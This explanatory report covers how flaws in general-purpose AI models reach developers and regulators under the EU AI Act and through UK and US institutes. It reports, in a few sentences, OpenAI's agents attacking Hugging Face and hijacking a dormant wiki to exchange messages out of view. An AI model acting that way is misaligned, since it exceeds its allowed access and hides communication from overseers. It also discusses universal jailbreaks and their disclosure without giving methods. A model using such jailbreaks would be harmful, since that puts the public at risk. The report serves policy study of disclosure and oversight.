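# Legal powers or voluntary testing: how flaws in general-purpose AI models reach governments and developers

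## What is a flaw in an AI model, and who tells whom about it?

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The company that makes a model is its developer (or "provider" in the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence). Developers test their models before release but do not find every flaw, and academics, hobbyists, criminals and government testers keep finding ways to make released models behave badly.

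Governments learn of these problems in two main ways: through legal requirements in the EU, and through agreements with developers in the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to a regulator, the AI Office, if their models carry "systemic risk", meaning that the models' capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. The AI Office can also demand information. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models with the developers' consent and pass on what they find.

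The European Commission, in its published answers to questions about the AI Act, says that a model becomes a system only once someone adds components such as a user interface. A flaw may therefore be in the model, in the filters around it or in the ordinary software of the product, and different people repair each of these.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and incidents

A flaw is a property of a model or its safeguards that allows unsafe or unintended behaviour, whether or not it has caused harm. Safeguards are measures that stop misuse or unsafe behaviour, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers or monitoring accounts. For example, a model asked to tidy a folder might sometimes delete files the user told it to keep. This is a flaw even if nobody has attacked the model or lost anything that mattered. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026),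 a survey of AI reporting channels and a design for a new one, also uses "flaw" as the broadest term, with or without malicious intent or harm.

A software vulnerability is a narrower category, a weakness in software that an attacker can exploit. For example, a bug in a chatbot's login page might let a stranger read another customer's conversations. That bug is in the page's code, not in the model, and engineers can find the faulty lines and rewrite them.

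A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. In October 2025 the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, the developer now called SpaceXAI, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

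Longpre and colleagues define an incident as an event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. In late November 2026 a cyberattack forced the UK's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of lawmakers that the attackers had used AI tools, as the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The authorities did not yet know who was responsible. An incident can therefore come to light before anyone knows which flaw caused it, or whether there was one. Flaws that have not led to an incident are more common. The AI Act's term "serious incident" is narrower, since it covers only events that meet a legal threshold of harm.

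The choice of word has practical effects because many reporting channels accept only one category. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run. Someone who finds the chemical-weapon jailbreak may therefore have nowhere to report it, unlike someone who finds the login bug.

### Why software disclosure practice fits models badly

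Software companies and security researchers have spent about thirty years working out how to handle vulnerabilities. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and the public only after the vendor has had enough time to fix the vulnerability. If a vulnerability affects several vendors, a coordinator can step in. Since 1988, the best-known coordinator, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, has received reports, coordinated fixes among the affected companies and published advisories once the fixes are out.

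Much of this depends on a vulnerability being clearly present in one version of a program and absent from the next. Longpre and colleagues point out that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so a flaw is closer to a failure rate than to a discrete defect. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) attributes the difference to models being shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, which makes their weaknesses harder to identify precisely, though sometimes easy to exploit.

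Suppose a prompt has a 1% chance of defeating a safeguard on each independent attempt. An engineer who tries it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90) and may well close the report as impossible to reproduce. An attacker who tries the same prompt 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^300).

By the same arithmetic, a repair may be only partial. If the developer cuts the failure rate tenfold, to one in 1,000, the attacker's chance over 300 attempts falls to about 26%, so the flaw is harder to exploit but not fixed. An outsider needs hundreds of attempts to confirm the improvement, and the developer can change the model at any time. Most people reach these models through the developer's servers and often cannot see which version they are using. Longpre and colleagues note that the original problem may no longer be reproducible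 after a change, which leaves the finder unable to show that it existed.

Developers and researchers disagree about how hard flaws are to fix. Google says it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims may be true. Research by one of these two researchers combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. With that many available, defenders could block one class quickly and still leave others open.

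One flaw can also affect several developers' models at once. The same happens in software when many products share a component, but that component usually has a maintainer, whereas no one maintains what rival models have in common. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes universal jailbreaks in leading models as coordination problems rather than single-vendor bugs. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Whoever finds the flaw has to write to each company separately, using a different form each time.

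UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre discussed the comparison with software in a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*. They supported public programmes for reporting ways around safeguards. But Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* that the two bodies left open how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use, how to mitigate reported weaknesses, and how to handle attacks that transfer between models. Software coordinators have working answers to most of these questions.

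### The three government bodies

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which created it by a decision of January 2024. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission says enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027.

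The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. In February 2025 its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, renamed it the AI Security Institute (Mark Say, *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). The government told Parliament that the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the parent ministry and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The institute has no power to compel developers to do anything.

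The US AI Safety Institute also dates from November 2023, when the Biden administration placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. The Investing News Network reported in *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, and that its tasks include voluntary agreements with developers. It stayed within NIST. An executive order of late September 2026 required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence on its website. Its agreements and tests from before that change carry the name CAISI. The Associated Press puts its budget at about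 $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

### Which way word travels

Relaying a flaw means telling those who can fix it or who need protection from it. Often an outsider is the first to know, and the first step is for that person to tell the developer. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% offered no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Few of those companies make leading models, so the percentages are a poor guide to the handful of developers that matter most.

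Barton-Cooper and Gleave give a closer account of that handful. Both want reform, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so they have an interest in the matter, but they quote specific contract terms. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons only from researchers they admit to a programme, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid disclosure outside the programme without its consent, even of jailbreaks it has already resolved. A researcher who reports a flaw this way may therefore be legally barred from telling a government or another affected developer. Anthropic runs a more open channel for cyber jailbreaks of one model, Claude Fable 5. Anyone may submit without signing an agreement, and finders may tell other affected companies.

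The developer may then report the flaw to a government. In the EU, the serious-incident duty requires developers to report serious incidents. In the UK, Burnham proposed only in November 2026 that developers should have to report incidents, as part of an international compact he hopes to conclude a year later, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. In the US, a White House task force is reviewing, among other things, how AI companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

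The two institutes mostly report in the opposite direction, from government to developer. The developer gives the institute access, and the institute attacks the model and its safeguards, then tells the developer the results. In remarks published by Computer Weekly, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the aim as working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before systems are widely used.

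Under the EU's incident duty, developers generally tell government about a flaw after it has caused harm, whereas the institutes tell developers what their tests find, often before any harm occurs. If UK AISI discovers a jailbreak while testing an unreleased model, it tells the developer, and the EU duty does not apply because nothing that could count as an incident has happened yet. If a criminal discovers the same jailbreak after release and uses it to cause serious harm, the developer must tell the AI Office. An institute learns of it only if the developer chooses to mention it or a later test finds it. This division is not absolute, since the AI Office can ask for documents at any time and the institutes also examine models already on sale.

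The last step, in which a government informs other developers or the public, has the fewest established procedures. UK AISI has said publicly that every system it tested was open to some kind of bypass, but a rival developer needs to know the method to check its own model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres to which companies and agencies would subscribe by topic, so that a report tagged with a model's name would automatically reach that model's developer. FLARE-AI is a working system with a similar aim. The finder fills in one form and chooses which developers, coordinators and databases receive it, but the system does not prepare reports in the form that regulators such as the AI Office require. Several large developers have agreed to share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask its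 members to publish how much they use the agreement.

### Three yardsticks

**Earliness** is the time from discovering a flaw to reporting it. If a tester finds a jailbreak on 1 March and tells the developer on 4 March, that is three days, even if the model has been on sale since January. A body that finds flaws sooner by looking harder therefore doesn't score better on this measure. Whether the report came before or after harm is a separate fact worth recording beside the number of days.

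**Completeness** is the share of known flaws that someone reports, together with the detail given. The share is harder to measure than the detail, because usually only the developer knows the total number of known flaws. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Of these details, most of the 12 reporting systems in the survey ask in a structured way only for the model's name. The forms range from 7 fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, on the form used by MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks. A long form speeds up the repair but discourages some people from reporting.

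**Accountability** means that someone outside the developer can both check the fix and impose a consequence if it fails. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers currently grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often against unpublished criteria, and set their own timetables for fixes. An institute that retests the model can discover that a fix has failed, but it cannot penalise the developer. A regulator's power to penalise is of little use if it has to take the developer's word that the fix works.

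## What must a developer report to the EU AI Office, and how soon?

The EU's reporting duty applies to few companies, because it covers only models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic), and the European Commission can designate other models (European Commission, 2025). In July 2025 the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign to show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, reproduces the part on incidents on its website *Safety & Security Chapter*, with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

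### The duty, phrase by phrase

The duty is a single clause, Article 55(1)(c), whose wording appears in Prighter's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

A developer must "keep track of" and "document" relevant information about serious incidents. It has to prepare for this before any harm occurs because, according to the Code, the evidence is often scattered and some of it may be gone by the time the developer learns of an incident. For example, a developer that deletes conversation logs after 30 days and learns of an attack on day 40 can no longer show what output its model gave the attacker.

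The developer must also report "without undue delay". The Act does not set a limit in days, so a company that takes three weeks to report can argue that a careful inquiry needed that long.

The report goes to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The clause does not require the developer to tell the victims, the public or rival developers whose models may have the same flaw. Under Article 55, the Act's confidentiality rules cover whatever the AI Office receives, including trade secrets.

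The report must cover the incident and "possible corrective measures", meaning what the developer could do to fix the problem. The clause does not require evidence that a fix worked. A separate clause, Article 55(1)(b), requires developers to reduce systemic risks.

### Which events count as serious incidents

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. They are:

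- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An event is a serious incident only if the harm has happened, because the definition uses the verb "leads to". Another law firm's summary, OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, uses "causes or may cause" instead, which would include near misses. Under the definition, if an AI agent (a model that acts by itself, using software tools) tries to shut down a power station and fails, the attempt is not a serious incident.

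The definition also covers AI systems, while Article 55 binds the developers of models. This makes little difference for a developer's own chatbot, which is plainly a system. It matters more when another company has built the product. If a hospital's software runs on another company's model and recommends a dangerous dose, the malfunction is in the hospital's system, and the model's developer may never hear of it.

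The word "indirectly" widens the definition considerably. The best guide to its meaning so far is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns a parallel duty on providers of high-risk AI systems. Both duties use the same definition, though the AI Office could read it differently for model developers. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives an example from the draft, in which an AI system analyses a patient's case wrongly and the harm follows only after a clinician acts on the result. The Commission would still count this as reportable. The draft sets a higher threshold for infringements of fundamental rights. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, they qualify only if they interfere significantly with protected rights and do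 so on a large scale.

### The Code's deadlines

Commitment 9 of the Code sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". The deadline for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within | Listed in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
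| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days | Not by name |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, to property or to the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident, not from the date of the harm or the date someone found the underlying flaw. The developer need not be certain about the cause, because a suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" is enough. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which Commitment 9 does not define.

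Developers must report a breach sooner than a death, probably because a power cut or an intrusion can still be spreading while the developer writes its report, and an authority that hears early can limit the damage.

Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks after the first report. A final report is due within 60 days after resolution. Commitment 9 has no rule on who decides that an incident is resolved and no limit on how long one can stay open, so a developer that never fixes a jailbreak could keep sending updates for years without having to file a final report. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the developer may report them together, as long as it meets the deadlines for the earliest.

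### What the reports must contain

The first report must give:

- the start and end dates of the incident, at least approximately
- the harm and the people it affected
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model involved
- a description of the available material on the model's involvement
- what the developer has done or intends to do
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do

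The developer can leave two further items for the later reports. One is a root cause analysis, which must describe the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. The other is any pattern in the developer's monitoring data that it can reasonably connect to the incident, such as figures on near misses.

The first report identifies who suffered harm and which model was involved, but another developer would need the inputs to check its own model, and those are part of the root cause analysis. Near misses are reported only as background to an incident that has already done harm.

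The Code's list of details to report omits the model's version and how the user accessed it. Developers need both to fix a flaw, and an official would need them for a retest. The list also omits the date the developer first learned of the flaw, so the AI Office could receive a complete report without finding out that the developer had known about the flaw for months.

Even so, the list is long by the standards of AI law. US state incident laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The Code requires developers to record any gaps in their knowledge, match the level of detail to the severity of the incident and keep their documentation for at least five years.

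On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for serious incident reports. Its fields follow Commitment 9, and a developer can use it to show compliance with Article 55(1)(c), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The Commission said the template would make reporting more consistent and transparent (MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025)). A law firm's commentary, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, notes that the template has no clear field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final. An official with several reports on the same incident would have to work out the stage of each from its contents.

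Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with data breach reports under EU privacy law, which do not automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

### Three invented cases

In each of these cases the developer has signed the Code and the model is on sale in the EU.

**A jailbreak that harms nobody.** On 1 March 2027 a researcher emails the developer a universal jailbreak that yields instructions for making a toxic gas. The developer's engineers reproduce it two days later. A safeguard has malfunctioned, but this has led to none of the four outcomes, so no deadline starts. The developer owes the AI Office no incident report, whether it repairs the flaw in a week or ignores it for a year.

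Suppose that on 10 May 2027 an attacker uses the same jailbreak in an attack, releasing the gas in a shopping centre and seriously injuring twelve people. On 20 May the police show the developer conversations from the suspect's laptop. The developer now knows that its model was involved, and its first report is due 15 days later, on 4 June. The attacker's decision to commit the crime came between the model's answer and the injuries, but it probably does not break the causal chain if a clinician's decision does not break it in the Commission's example.

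If the developer files on 4 June, its first update is due by 2 July. If it closes the jailbreak and resolves the incident on 16 July, the final report, with the root cause analysis, is due by 14 September. The AI Office would first hear of the attack 95 days after the researcher's email and might not get a full account of the method until day 197, even though the developer had met every deadline. If the police had never contacted the company, and nobody there had connected the news reports with its model, no deadline would have started.

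A death would shorten the period to 10 days, still counted from 20 May. Commitment 9 has no rule for a death after that limit has passed, for example if one of the injured died on 2 June.

In a hypothetical theft, an intruder copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on 1 June 2027. An alarm on 3 June makes the theft reasonably likely, so the first report is due on 8 June. If the security staff reasonably believe the alarm is false and confirm the theft only on 20 June, the deadline moves to 25 June. The developer's judgement of what is likely can therefore shift the deadline by more than two weeks.

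The theft of the weights has a reporting deadline because the Code lists it. Under Article 3(49) alone, it is unclear whether the developer would have to report it, because nobody is hurt, no infrastructure has failed and the developer still has its copy of the weights. Someone would have to argue that copying them is serious harm to property. A developer outside the Code might conclude that it owed no report until the thief used the model to injure someone.

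### How a flaw can reach the AI Office without an incident

The AI Office can still learn of the jailbreak in the first case from the Model Report, which describes a model's risks and safeguards. Every signatory must provide this report by the time it puts the model on the market. A signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory supplies an interim version without delay. Signatories may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

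The report should reveal any flaw that the developer knows of before release. It must include all test results relevant to the model's systemic risks, a description of the safeguards and their limits, and, so far as confidentiality agreements allow, the available reports of independent evaluators. The developer must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples would probably miss an intermittent flaw. If an attack succeeds once in 100 attempts, the chance that five random samples include a success is only about 5% (1 − 0.99^5).

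Flaws discovered after release are less certain to appear in the report, because the developer decides whether its case for treating the risks as acceptable still holds. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that case. The Code's examples include near misses involving the same model or a similar one, so a near miss with a rival's model could oblige a developer to reassess its own. The developer must complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and give it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

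Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They may skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report. A new jailbreak can be discovered in a model that has not changed, so a developer could rely on this exception and not update the report to include it.

Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reported that in July 2026 the AI Office told signatories they can analyse how people use a model as part of their monitoring after release, and use the findings in the risk assessment. Developers that do this should notice misuse sooner. The Code requires signatories to look through police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and companies that build on their models where they can report an incident.

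People outside the developer's management can approach the AI Office themselves, though most of its channels are for breaches of the law and not for flaws as such. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three:

- Engineers, contractors and other insiders can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool and answer follow-up questions without giving their names.
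- Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain if they suspect that its developer has infringed Articles 53 to 55.
- The general complaints tool is open to anyone who gives a name and contact details, but it excludes the obligations on general-purpose models.

An outside researcher with a working jailbreak fits none of these well. The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to the developer, and a jailbreak does not by itself show that the developer has broken the Act.

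The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software products, creates a separate reporting duty. Since September 2026 it has required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The warning goes to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the AI Office. The law covers "products with digital elements", which include a chatbot app that users install. It is less clear whether it covers a model that customers reach only as an online service. A manufacturer would have to report attackers who used a bug in such an app to read other customers' conversations, but it is much less clear that it would have to report someone who jailbreaks the model inside the app.

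### Developers and models at the edge of the duty

Developers that have not signed the Code still have the duty in Article 55(1)(c), but the Code's deadlines do not bind them. They must show the European Commission that they comply by other adequate means, and it wants them to report how they intend to do so. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* expects the AI Office to look for comparable standards in practice, though holding these companies to the Code's terms would undermine its voluntary nature. If a non-signatory reported a death after 20 days, the AI Office would have to argue that this was undue delay, whereas it could cite the Code's 10-day limit against a signatory.

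Models released before August 2025 have a grace period until 2 August 2027. It covers OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the leaders of the drafting group named as the most advanced models on the EU market in July 2025. The grace period will matter less as developers withdraw old models, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using it. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed obligations for high-risk AI systems but not the start of the duties on general-purpose models (Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)).

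The law is unclear for models that are not yet on the market. In *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, The Next Web interprets Article 55's duties as applying only once a developer has placed a model on the market. On this reading, a developer could run its most capable and least restricted models in-house without having to report on them. OpenAI said that an internal research model it had never released was mainly responsible for its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

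There are good arguments against that reading. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* reproduces the Act's explanation of the duty, which applies if "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that the Commission's guidelines also apply the obligations throughout a model's lifecycle. The Code's signatories have committed to reporting on the same basis. However, recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not create duties on their own. The case for reporting is therefore strong for a model being prepared for release, particularly if its developer has signed the Code, and weaker for one that the developer never means to sell.

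### Could future incidents escape the duty?

Lawyers and analysts also disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack meets the definition of a serious incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, cite the same article but are more sceptical. They say the definition arguably does not cover the attack, since nobody died or was injured, no critical infrastructure failed, and it infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. They add that the Commission has clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that this guidance is not binding. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office anyway.

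The underlying problem is that the Code's five-day category explicitly covers breaches, while the Act's four outcomes do not, and a voluntary code cannot add a fifth outcome to a statute. A signatory that did not report a breach could therefore argue that it had violated the Code but not the Act. Its position would be weak, since it could hardly rely on the Code to show compliance after ignoring one of the Code's deadlines. A company that never signed would have a better argument.

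Misbehaviour that does no measurable harm fits the definition less well. OpenAI also filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. Nothing was stolen, and The Next Web points out that unintended behaviour without a concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief of September 2026, recommends that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena, who discuss mainly US state laws, would include model theft and loss of control even where no harm has followed. They argue that officials often need the information in a report to tell whether an event points to a wider danger.

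The objection to a wider duty is that it could produce too many reports. Some leading models have so many universal jailbreaks that, if each had to be reported separately within days, the AI Office could receive hundreds of reports about a single model, most of them on flaws that nobody had exploited. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports, which companies could combine and anonymise, with rapid notice only for the most severe events. The EU's existing Model Report would suit this purpose. If signatories had to list newly discovered universal jailbreaks in it every six months, whether or not the model had changed, the AI Office would learn of the flaw in the first invented case by early September at the latest, without a separate incident report for each discovery.

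## What can the AI Office demand, test and order?

Under the incident duty, developers must tell the AI Office about serious harm, but they do not have to report many other flaws. The Office has to ask about those flaws or run its own tests to find them, and it has had legal powers to do both since 2 August 2026. The powers formally belong to the European Commission, which alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and leaves most of the work to the AI Office.

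According to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and that these may intensify now that it has formal powers to fall back on.

### Requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that developers must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, such as technical documentation and incident records. It can also request any other information it needs to assess whether a developer complies with the Act. It can make either request without a prior incident, complaint or suspicion.

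A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Act doesn't say how long the deadline should be. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let a developer ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. The developer's lawyers can answer on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for their answers.

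In the first invented case, the developer could lawfully keep the universal jailbreak to itself until someone used it to cause serious harm. But if the AI Office asks for every universal jailbreak the developer has confirmed in the past year, the developer probably has to answer, because Article 55 requires it to reduce systemic risks and the list helps to show whether it has. If it knows of 40 jailbreaks and lists ten, it can be punished just for supplying incomplete information. A request can therefore oblige a developer to disclose flaws that it had no duty to report. However, officials have to think of the question, and they need some way of noticing that the list is incomplete.

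### Testing the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can check compliance this way if the answers to its information requests are insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The words "in particular" mean that the Office can start a systemic-risk investigation without an alert, and it doesn't have to request information first.

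Before asking for access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards. Unlike the compliance dialogues, this is a formal step in the Act. The Commission's request for access must state the reasons for it and set a deadline.

The implementing regulation allows very deep access. The Commission can ask for:

- the model through an application programming interface (API), the channel that other software uses to send it queries
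- the source code and the model weights
- the infrastructure that runs the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it
- any level of access that the developer gives its own employees

The Commission can also specify a minimum speed and volume of queries. This matters for intermittent flaws, which may take hundreds of attempts to show up. If a developer limited the Office to 20 queries a day, a test of 300 attempts would take 15 days.

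The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's tests, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Logs could show the developer which prompts the testers were using, and it could then block those prompts without repairing the underlying weakness. Switching off logging also means that the developer depends on the Office to tell it what went wrong.

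The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can pick members of the scientific panel directly or recruit others through an open call or a procurement procedure. It must consider whether a candidate has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the candidate. An automatic ban could exclude many of the people who know how to attack these models, because they have worked for the companies that make them. The developer can submit reasoned objections to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

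These powers apply to models. For an AI system, such as a chatbot, that a developer builds on its own model, the Office can also inspect the developer's premises and interview people, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Articles 91 and 92 contain no equivalent powers for models.

### Commitments and orders

If the AI Office finds a problem, the Commission can "request" measures under Article 93. The word is milder than the effect, because a developer that does not comply risks a fine. The Commission can request:

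- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duties to report incidents and reduce systemic risks. If a developer fails to file an incident report, the Commission can fine the developer or demand the same facts under Article 91, but Article 93 gives it no clear basis for ordering the developer to file. The Commission also needs an evaluation before it can order a developer to mitigate a risk. Neither a convincing report from an outside researcher nor the developer's own test results would be enough.

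The only condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model is the general one that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". These measures work best on models that people use through the developer's servers. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, withdrawing the model prevents new official copies but doesn't remove existing ones.

The Office may hold another structured dialogue before the Commission requests a measure. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during this dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, the developer might promise to retrain a filter within 60 days and let the Office repeat its tests. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, under which companies can offer remedies to end an investigation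 without a formal finding that they broke the law. The Commission can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments, if measures prove ineffective or if it closed the case based on misleading information.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings and without waiting for an evaluation. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

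A developer could argue against such an order, though. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, and the Act required the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, not to create new powers. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to base any fine on the underlying infringement.

### Fines

Article 101 sets a single ceiling of 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the developer intentionally or negligently did one of the following:

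- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- failed to comply with a request for information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failed to give access for an evaluation

Article 101 has no lower tier of fines for ignoring a request or refusing access, so Christoph is wrong to give a ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. He may have been thinking of Article 99(5), which Mondaq cites as covering false information given to national authorities about AI systems. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million for ignoring a request, not the €200 million that a 1% ceiling would give. The €15 million ceiling applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

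The high maximum fine for procedural offences removes an incentive to hide infringements. If the fine for refusing access were a third of the fine for the infringement that access would reveal, a developer with something to hide might prefer to refuse.

Before it fines a developer, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The developer can ask to see the Commission's file. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the documents without redactions, but they may not share the confidential parts with the developer. When it sets the fine, the Commission weighs the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and takes account of any commitments, including those in a code of practice.

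The developer can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Under *Recital 169* (2024), as reproduced by DATUREX, the Court can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, so a developer could also challenge a binding decision on access or interim measures.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court. If a developer gave a false answer on 1 September 2026 and the Commission sent a further request about it on 1 September 2030, the Commission could fine the developer until September 2035.

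### The first requests

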